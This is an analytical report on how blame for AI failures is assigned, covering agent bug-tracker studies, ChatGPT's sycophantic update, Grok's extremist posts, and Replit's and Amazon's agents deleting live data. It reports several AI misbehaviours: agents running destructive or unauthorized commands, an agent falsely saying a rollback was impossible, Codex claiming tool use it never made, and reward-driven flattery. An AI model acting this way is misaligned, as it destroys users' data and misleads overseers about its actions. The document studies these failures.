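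None of the five causes is the model itself, although the main symptom in 10.7% of the incidents was poor answers. The authors must have traced those answers to one of the five causes, since every incident had to be assigned to one. Models may still often be at fault. A model that has always been bad at arithmetic, for example, is unlikely to cause a high-severity incident, because nothing about the service has changed.

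The 14.1% is the closest figure in the table to user error. These customers caused a failure, which is different from misdiagnosing one, and the study doesn't record what they thought had happened.

The repair often gave little indication of the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers fixed code in only 7.6%, because restoring an earlier version or improvising a workaround is usually faster. Another 19.7% ended without any repair, as when a service retried failed requests until they worked. In 10.0%, customers or partners made the fix. For example, Microsoft's engineers might advise a customer to rewrite prompts that produced strange answers.

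In a later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined a narrower set of failures, 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine (the program that runs the model), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. Monitors detected about 74% of the incidents, a higher share than in the earlier study, but the two samples differ too much to show that monitoring improved.

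When several things had contributed to an incident, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came first in the written summary. The official cause could therefore depend on the order in which an engineer described the events.

In one of their cases, the front end returned a timeout error on long requests, so the customer saw a failure even though the model eventually produced an answer on the servers behind it. Other engine faults are harder to recognize, because a user who receives wrong output has little reason to suspect the engine. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which over 35% caused wrong output, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash.

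### How 32,373 tickets became 255 faults

Both Microsoft studies assign each incident a single cause, which works badly for failures that need two things to go wrong together. Chen and colleagues (a different Chen) set out to collect such failures. They searched tickets opened up to April 2026 in the public trackers of four projects. Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI are finished assistants that people run in a terminal, while LangChain and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents around a model of the developer's choice.

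| Tickets left after each step | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tickets | 8,523 | 12,662 | 9,314 | 1,874 | 32,373 |
| Bug reports | 6,290 | 4,434 | 6,365 | 1,072 | 18,161 |
| Could reach a model call | 2,428 | 2,802 | 5,308 | 750 | 11,288 |
| Enough discussion | 963 | 1,201 | 545 | 328 | 3,037 |
| Needed model and harness | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

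The researchers first used keyword filters to remove feature requests, questions and similar tickets. They then removed bugs that occur before the program contacts a model, such as a failed installation. From the rest, they kept tickets that had drawn enough attention to be worth studying. For Codex and Gemini-CLI, this meant a linked code change or comments from at least three people besides the reporter. LangChain tickets needed both, and CrewAI tickets needed a linked change and one commenter besides the reporter.

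Two of the researchers read the remaining 3,037 tickets and judged that 255 of them, or 8.4%, described failures that depended on a particular response from the model. The true share among all agent failures could be quite different, because the filters removed every ticket that nobody discussed, and people may argue longest about faults at the boundary between two components.

### A missing name in CrewAI

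CrewAI lets several agents work as a team. One agent can use a tool to ask another a question, and the model must name the coworker to ask. In CrewAI ticket 668, the model called the tool without naming a coworker.

The harness set the missing name to None, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to check how the coworker's name began, which Python can't do with an empty value. The user got the error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'", with no mention of a coworker or a missing name.

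The user noticed the weakness in the harness only because the model didn't name a coworker. If the harness had checked for a name and asked the model to try again, the user would probably never have noticed the model's mistake.

The same kind of mistake can produce different symptoms in different harnesses. In 62 of the study's tickets, the model gave a tool unexpected values. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such tickets described a crash, because the toolkit tends to pass Python's errors straight through. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 tickets of this kind described an agent repeating itself without making progress. Grouping these tickets by symptom would separate failures that began in much the same way.

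Sometimes the model does nothing wrong. In one Gemini-CLI ticket, it wrote a good description of a code change and put some words between backticks, as programmers often do. The harness passed the text to the command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command to run, and the words disappeared. The researchers included this failure because it depended on what the model wrote, so when they say that a model's response "triggered" a bug, they aren't necessarily blaming the model.

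Many of these faults are hard for users even to notice. In 108 of the 255 tickets, the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. For example, Codex told one user that it had inspected network traffic in a browser's developer tools. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

### Who blamed what

Users proposed or demanded a change to the harness in 168 of the 255 tickets (66%). In 114 of these, a user had written code for the change. In another 49, users complained about the harness, and in five they blamed both the harness and the model. Users blamed the model alone in seven tickets (3%) and took no position in 80 (31%).

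This is almost the opposite of the complaints about Claude, in which many users blamed the model. The people in these trackers are mostly programmers who can read the harness's code, which probably makes them better at diagnosis. But they can fix only the harness, since no user can retrain GPT-5. A user who thinks the model is careless may still write a patch for the harness, and the study counts any ticket with such a patch as favoring a harness fix. The filters also made tickets with linked code changes more likely to be included, especially for LangChain and CrewAI. The 66% therefore reflects what users could change as well as what they believed.

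Developers merged a harness fix in 62 tickets (24%) and said the model needed improvement in 39 (15%). In 116 (46%) they took part without settling what needed fixing, perhaps by asking for more information, and in 38 (15%) no developer replied. The study counts tickets where developers blamed the model but also merged a harness fix only as harness fixes, so developers may have blamed the model in more than 39 tickets.

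Of the 114 tickets with a user's patch, developers merged a fix in 43 and blamed the model in four. The other 67 ended without a clear decision. That doesn't mean developers rejected the users' diagnoses, since patches can stall because they are badly written or because nobody has time to test them.

### The 19 disagreements

In 19 of the 255 tickets (7%), users wanted a harness fix and developers said the model needed to improve. But 154 tickets had no clear developer position, and including them in the total counts them as agreement. Among the other 101, where developers either merged a harness fix or blamed the model, the share is 19%.

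Neither denominator is ideal. The 101 tickets still include some in which users took no position and so couldn't have disagreed with anyone. The 19 are also almost half of the 39 tickets in which developers named the model.

| What the model did | Tickets | Harness fix merged | Developers named the model | Disagreements | Share of all | Share of clear positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 | 10 | 15% | 30% |
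| Gave a tool unexpected values | 62 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 5% | 11% |
| Broke the required message format | 49 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 6% | 13% |
| Took a valid action the harness couldn't handle | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Made a false statement | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 33% |
| Returned nothing | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 50% |
| Produced or retrieved too much text | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Used a tool or field name that doesn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

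More than half of the disagreements concern instructions that the model ignored. This makes sense, because a harness can check whether a tool call contains a name much more easily than whether the model respected a user's wishes. Some rows in the last column are based on very few tickets, and the 50% is one ticket out of two.

By subtraction, 15 of the 19 disagreements come from the 49 tickets in which users only complained about the harness, and four from the 114 in which they had written a patch. A working patch may have helped persuade developers that the harness was worth fixing. The counting rule also contributes to the difference, because a ticket with a merged patch can't count as a disagreement.

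### Why the users may have been right

These disagreements don't prove that users were wrong, because a fault can have more than one possible repair. In the CrewAI example, OpenAI or another model maker could train a model to name the coworker every time, and CrewAI could make its harness check for the name. Someone who proposes either repair can be right. A user can also propose a repair without claiming that the lack of it caused the fault.

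In Codex ticket 5807, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record which version of a file the model had read, and check that this version was still current before editing. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." The answer is a good reason to doubt that the check would be easy to build, but the user may still have been right about how the changes were lost. The user then proposed other workarounds, and the developer hadn't replied to them when the study ended.

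Codex ticket 10828 is harder to attribute to either the model or the surrounding software. The agent wrote that it was continuing and would return when the work was complete, but it had already stopped. According to OpenAI's description of the agent's loop, a message from the model to the user ends the turn in Codex, so the model handed control back to the user by announcing that it would continue. One user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, while a developer saw little to do except train the model better. The developer's view is reasonable, because every normal turn also ends with a message and the harness can't easily detect which endings are unexpected. But the harness could show clearly that the agent is no longer working, so that the user at least doesn't wait for nothing.

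Which components developers control also influences their answers. OpenAI makes both Codex and the models it normally runs, so a Codex developer who blames the model is passing the problem to colleagues. LangChain can't retrain the many models that people connect to its toolkit. When a model was told to answer YES or NO and replied "Not relevant (NO)", LangChain's developers changed the harness to accept the longer answer, even though the model hadn't followed the instruction.

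This is a problem for researchers who infer causes from repairs. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,268 bugs from people building agents. For code changes, they treated the version before the fix as faulty, and for forum questions they relied on confirmed answers. This is sensible for a misspelled function name. In the case of the YES-or-NO ticket, the same reasoning would place the fault in the harness just because the developers made the change there. Islam and colleagues reduce the problem by including a separate cause for model output in the wrong format and by letting annotators mark the responsible component as unknown.

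A more serious fault in July 2026 also involved the user's settings. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can touch) or automatic review. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that points to the user's main folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real main folder by mistake.

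The model made the error, but a sandbox could have kept it from destroying anything important. A user who blamed the model and an engineer who blamed the missing sandbox would each have identified a necessary cause of the loss. Techzine reported that developers had also lost entire production databases. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't obviously cover those losses, since companies rarely keep a production database in a home folder.

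Developers can test the two possible repairs separately. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the model response that exposed a bug, so that developers can replay it without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake. For the CrewAI ticket, developers could replay the saved call, which lacks a name, in a harness that checks for missing names. If the agent recovers, the harness fix is enough for that failure.

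They could then run a newer model many times with the old harness. Suppose the original model leaves out the name in 5% of calls. If the newer one did the same, and the calls were independent, the chance of seeing no omissions in 100 calls would be only 0.6%, so finding none would be good evidence of improvement. If both tests succeed, the choice between the repairs depends on cost and on who can make them. The harness fix would protect CrewAI users whichever model they connect, while the better model would also help people who use other harnesses.

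## Explanations from the company and from the AI itself: ChatGPT, Grok and Replit

Three AI products failed in public in 2025, and explanations followed quickly. OpenAI explained ChatGPT's sudden flattery within a week. xAI gave several explanations over four days for Grok's praise of Hitler. Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's database and explained why as soon as the customer asked. Nobody doubted that AI was involved in these failures, but the early explanations were incomplete, and one of the agent's statements was false.

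### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it agreed with nearly everything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could harm people who rely on ChatGPT emotionally. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

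OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, says the main reason was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It doesn't say what had changed in training. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and much preferred OpenAI's second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

According to the second account, OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

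An invented example shows how two individually harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer four points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer three points higher. The honest answer still wins by one point if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by two if both are added.

There is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, because restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers. The evidence about which parts mattered is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It could test this by training the model with all eight combinations of the three changes and measuring the flattery in each version, but neither post reports such an experiment.

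Users who said that the model had got worse were literally right this time, unlike those who said it about Claude. Some outsiders suspected the system prompt instead. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change to it that may have been responsible. According to OpenAI, training caused the fault, and a prompt change was only part of the fix.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results, and it decided to release the update.

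Those numbers were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI judges its small user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained this way will probably get good ratings in a trial whether or not its answers are good.

### Grok's extremist posts, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, a statement on Grok's account mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 11, xAI published a third explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

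According to xAI, the model itself was not at fault. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, engineers changed code that handles requests before they reach the model, and accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. Among other things, these told Grok that it was "maximally based", that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. This last instruction led Grok to post more hateful content in threads that were already full of it. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the change, and deleted the added instructions.

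To find the lines responsible, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behavior stopped, a method called ablation. It blamed three lines, about offending people, tone, and replying "just like a human". This is the right kind of experiment, but xAI didn't publish the answers from these tests or how often each version produced extremist text.

Many people suspected the training data. In a letter to Musk, members of the House of Representatives asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, said in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied to the House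 members that the incident involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning", according to Jewish Insider. This may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the training data as a cause, because a model can learn hateful text in training and produce it only months later, when new instructions encourage it.

Others thought Grok had roughly followed xAI's instructions. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok repeated the views of the media. Over the weekend before the posts, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats this line as the apparent cause. xAI's technical account doesn't mention it. xAI removed the line on July 8, the same day it switched off the bot,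 so the fact that the posts stopped doesn't show which instructions had contributed to them.

xAI's explanation also doesn't account for an earlier post. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok posted on July 5 that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. This was much milder than praising Hitler, but it came two days before the faulty code change and apparently a day before the new public instruction, so neither can have caused it.

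Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", which seems too generous. xAI may have added the old instructions by accident, but someone there had once written them on purpose, and the line that xAI deliberately added that weekend was a similar instruction.

### What outsiders could check about Grok

Outsiders could compare the times of Grok's posts with xAI's account if someone had saved a screenshot before xAI deleted the post. They could also test Grok repeatedly as its instructions changed, as The New York Times did. The Decoder reports that by July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. These results show that xAI's instructions could change the political slant of Grok's answers, but not that they produced the posts about Hitler.

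xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after an episode in May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. The published instructions were of limited use for checking the July explanation because they don't show what other code adds before a request reaches the model, and xAI attributed the July fault to that code.

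A better test would need the version of Grok that was running on July 8. Researchers could give it the same threads under four conditions: with the old instructions, with the public "politically incorrect" line, with both, and with neither. If extremist answers appeared only with the old instructions, xAI's account would look much stronger. If they also appeared with neither, training would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also give the old instructions to other companies' models. If those models still didn't praise Hitler, something about Grok's training must have contributed. These tests could not establish whether xAI added the instructions by accident.

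After xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, some users who asked for its surname got "MechaHitler" again, but this time xAI gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about the earlier posts. Filing these reports with the earlier ones would be a false merge, because the earlier fault was in the instructions and this one was in how Grok used search results. The two faults are still related, since the meme would not have existed without the first.

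### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted the app's live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database.

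Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune credits him with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both are reasonable, since he used the company's restore function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the live data behind an app). According to The Stack, he also confirmed that Replit had backups and a one-click restore.

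| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted the production data | Masad confirmed this |
| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days |
| It "panicked instead of thinking" | No known record could confirm this |

The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that could still be restored.

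### Why a model's explanation isn't a log

A log is a record that a program writes as events happen, and its entries stay the same each time an engineer reads them. An agent explains its own failure afterwards, when a user asks, for example, why it deleted the data. The model generates a likely reply from the conversation so far, and it may generate a different one if the user asks again.

Some of that reply can still be accurate. If the conversation includes the command that deleted the data, the model can read it and describe it correctly, as any other reader could. The model may have no information about whether a backup exists, because that depends on Replit's systems. Missing information is a more likely explanation than a lie, which is what Lemkin called it, because a later Replit post, summarized by Plushcap, lists better use of documentation among the agent's improvements. The model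 is even less able to explain why it deleted the data, since the conversation doesn't contain a record of the calculations that led it to choose the command. "Panicked" is therefore best read as the kind of word people use in apologies. Tom's Hardware quotes that explanation and reports that the agent, when prompted, rated the disaster 95 out of 100.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and asked it to write an apology to Replit. A model is likely to produce a confession after a page of accusations. The agent's confession happened to be right about the deletion, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* found that agents also spoil correct work after users falsely accuse them of mistakes. Anyone who wants an agent's account should ask a neutral question in several fresh sessions and check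 the answers against the command history.

Grok's replies show that a chatbot can give several explanations for the same event. On July 8 it attributed its posts to Musk's "recent tweaks", and later that day to "an earlier model iteration", though xAI says it hadn't changed the model. After xAI published its explanation, Grok also cited old code. Grok can read posts on X and could have repeated the company's explanation, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm it. In August, after X briefly suspended Grok's account, it gave users reasons ranging from technical bugs to its statements about Gaza. Musk replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).

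A confident tone doesn't help in choosing among these answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) reports that chatbots remained overconfident even when they were wrong. Low confidence is more informative, and the researchers advise against trusting an answer when the chatbot expresses doubt about it.

Training may make these accounts more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes a report on OpenAI's attempts to get a model to describe how it did a task and admit to any misconduct, which it does most of the time. That could help engineers decide which sessions to examine. They would still need the logs, because they can't tell whether a confession is accurate just by reading it.

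### What set off each failure and what let it do harm

The "cause" of an AI failure can mean either what triggered it or what allowed it to do harm, such as the lack of a sandbox when GPT-5.6 deleted users' files.

| Episode | What set it off | What let it do harm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The April training update | No release test for flattery; favorable user ratings outweighed testers' doubts |
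| Grok | Old instructions added on July 7, by xAI's account | A model able to produce such text; hateful threads in its prompt; no effective check before posting |
| Replit | The agent's command to delete data | The agent could change live data; the freeze didn't block commands |

This distinction removes much of the conflict between xAI and its critics over Grok. The added instructions may have set off the posts, as xAI says, while Grok's training made them possible, as the House members say. In that case, deleting the instructions would stop these posts but leave Grok vulnerable to the next badly written prompt.

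Replit's product need not have changed that day. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the company at first used a single database for both development and production. An agent experimenting with an app could therefore damage the app's live data at any time. If agents ran a destructive command in one session out of 10,000, and customers started 100,000 sessions a week, there would be about ten deletions a week. A more careful model might halve that number, but denying agents access to live data would prevent these deletions entirely.

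Replit restricted the agent's access by separating the development and production databases, and its current documentation says that the agent can't modify the production one. Some risk remains, because when a user publishes an app, Replit also applies changes in the development database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to production. Rolling back to a checkpoint wouldn't undo that, because according to Replit's recovery guide, a rollback now restores only the development database. Users can recover production data by a separate method, but an agent that told a customer today that a rollback couldn't restore it would be right.

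## Public events blamed on AI: a Tesla crash, the Apple Card and an Amazon outage

Nobody disputed that an AI agent had deleted the database at Replit, but in other public events people disagree about whether AI was responsible. Investigators may need years to collect the evidence to settle an accusation that made headlines within a day.

### A Tesla with nobody at the wheel

On the evening of April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential street in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire. The two men inside died. One was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, and a local constable told television stations that nobody had been driving. The Associated Press's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) repeated this but noted that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on.

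Fox Business went further, writing in an article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* that deputies believed the car was "a driverless Tesla on Autopilot". Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. The theory sounded plausible because, according to The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver’s seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021), investigators at the scene were "100 percent certain" that the driver's seat had been empty, and the men's wives had reportedly heard them discussing Autopilot minutes earlier.

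The officers saw an empty driver's seat after a crash and a long fire. They wrongly inferred that it had also been empty before the crash, and others wrongly inferred that Autopilot had been driving.

Tesla objected within days. Elon Musk said the data recovered so far showed Autopilot was off, and another executive, Lars Moravy, said the bent steering wheel meant someone had been sitting behind it. They turned out to be right, but Tesla had an interest in saying so, and the public couldn't check the data.

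The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took almost two years to complete its investigation. In an October 2021 update, NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats had been occupied and that an impact had damaged the steering wheel. Its final report, in February 2023, concluded that the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after the crash. Security video showed both men getting into the front seats, and the car traveled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. The car's data recorder showed that the driver's seat belt was connected at the time of the crash and that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity", according to Insurance Journal's *Driver in Suspicious Texas Tesla Crash Apparently Moved to Rear Seat* (2023). Moravy had said that all the belts were unbuckled afterwards, which is consistent with the driver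 unbuckling his belt and climbing into the back.

The NTSB took a similar car to the same street to find out whether Autopilot could have been involved. Autopilot needs both a steering feature and a cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic. The steering feature wouldn't turn on because the street had no lane lines. The cruise control did turn on, but only up to 30 miles per hour, while the crashed car had reached 67, as Fortune (2023) reported. Tesla's data also showed that the driver had never used Autopilot since buying the car, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NTSB finds no evidence Autopilot was active in fatal Texas crash*. The street test doesn't rely on Tesla's data and is strong evidence by itself.

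NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the Texas limit. AI had no known part in the crash.

News agencies reported the finding, but in 2024 the title of the AI Incident Database's record still described the car as using adaptive cruise control, although it had been going more than twice as fast as that feature allowed on the street. All nine articles in the record were from 2021.

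A later Texas crash was less clear-cut. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 going more than 70 miles per hour crashed into a house in Katy, also near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving, a more capable system than Autopilot, but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Associated Press (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame, which seems right, though the NTSB hasn't explained why the driver pressed the pedal.

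The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), dated the day after the crash, repeats the driver's account as fact and names the wrong Tesla system. It classifies the death as an AI incident because the car was "operating under Autopilot". A tracker should record separately whether a system was on, whether it was in control, and whether it caused the harm. In the Katy crash, the system appears to have been on, but it does not appear to have been in control or to have caused the death.

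Famous cases like these two crashes can't show how often people wrongly blame driver-assistance software, because disputes over the cause often make cases famous. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, reviewed a much broader set of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was "initially alleged to have been in use".

### The Apple Card's credit limits

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card launched that August. Apple marketed the card, but the bank Goldman Sachs decided who got credit and how much. Goldman had offered Hansson a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. Hansson blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm and said customer service couldn't explain the difference.

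Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, according to a statement by the New York regulator quoted in MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019). Many other users posted similar stories, and the regulator opened an investigation within days.

An audit needs cases chosen without regard to the result, but people posted theirs in the Twitter thread because of the result. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) was therefore too generous in describing the thread as "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit". A reporter for Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply, and he got a $7,500 limit while she had $20,000, though their credit scores were nearly identical.

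Suppose 100,000 couples apply, and in 1% of them one partner gets a limit ten times the other's for reasons unrelated to sex. About 500 wives and 500 husbands would then have much lower limits than their partners. If people are already talking about discrimination against women, most of the wives' stories might reach Twitter but few of the husbands', which would make even an unbiased lender look biased. The thread was a good reason to investigate, but it couldn't show whether the lender was biased.

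The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. According to the report, the department's staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch up to the first complaints. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding factors such as income or credit score constant.

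The investigation covered both kinds of lending discrimination recognized in US law. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a forbidden characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. The Department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

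The Department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on every person who had filed a discrimination complaint with it. The bank could do so each time, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. But the spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

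This is much better evidence than the tweets, but the report leaves out the regression's estimates, their margins of error and the list of factors held constant, so outsiders can't tell how small a difference the analysis could have detected. Hansson's own case was probably not in the data, because the 400,000 applicants were New Yorkers and he and his wife lived in a community property state, which New York is not. Goldman Sachs reviewed the files of Hansson's and Wozniak's wives and raised their limits to match their husbands' within days. The original limits may have been mistakes, or the bank may only have wanted the story to end.

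### Why the Apple Card finding doesn't settle every complaint

The finding applies to men and women with the same credit characteristics, so men and women could still have received different amounts of credit overall. If a lender gives a $20,000 limit to everyone with a strong credit history and $5,000 to everyone else, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women have a strong history, the average limit is $14,000 for men and $11,000 for women. A regression that holds credit history constant will correctly find no difference, even though the average limit for women is 21% lower.

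Whether that is unfair depends partly on why the histories differ. If a couple put only the husband's name on the mortgage, each payment builds his credit record and not hers, even if she pays half. The Department gives another example, payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that tend to go to people with few alternatives. Payday lenders don't usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports, so a borrower's record can suffer from a default without benefiting from repayment. The Department acknowledges that a lender that uses these records can obey the law and still pass on old inequalities. Linda Lacewell, who headed the Department, said in American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* that the inquiry was a reminder of continuing "disparities in access to credit".

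Almost everyone who complained to the Department was surprised by a bad offer because they were used to better ones. People who expect to be turned down have less reason to complain, so most complaints came from people who could get credit elsewhere.

Hansson was also right about the customer service. The law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, and Goldman Sachs made customers wait six months before they could appeal their terms, a rule it dropped soon after the tweets. The Department concluded that the bank seemed unprepared for surprising results from its complex model, and that internal deadlines had made this worse. The bank later explained the decisions to the regulator, so it could have explained them earlier.

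A tracker that closed this report as "no discrimination found" would lose the valid complaint about transparency, but leaving the original accusation in place is no better. The AI Incident Database includes the word "allegedly" in the title of *Incident 92*, yet in 2026 one of the annotations under it still stated, "There was a gender bias in the rates and credit limits". The entry lists six articles but not the Department's report.

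### Amazon and its coding agent Kiro

The Department could demand records from Goldman Sachs. But when people blamed an AI agent for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, no outside investigator had the records.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and that no second person had to approve their changes. The Financial Times also described another outage involving an AI tool. The story spread quickly as an example of the danger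 of letting AI agents act alone.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

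Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the change, and the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed it to. They disagree more sharply about the other outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the incident involved only an internal system.

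Most of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a "cause". If the reports are accurate, Kiro's decision triggered the December outage and the engineer's excessive permissions allowed it to do harm, much as in the Replit incident. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one. Gizmodo is right about this event, while Amazon's argument is a good reason to fix the permissions, since that protects against errors by people as well as agents. Amazon now requires a second person's review for access to live systems.

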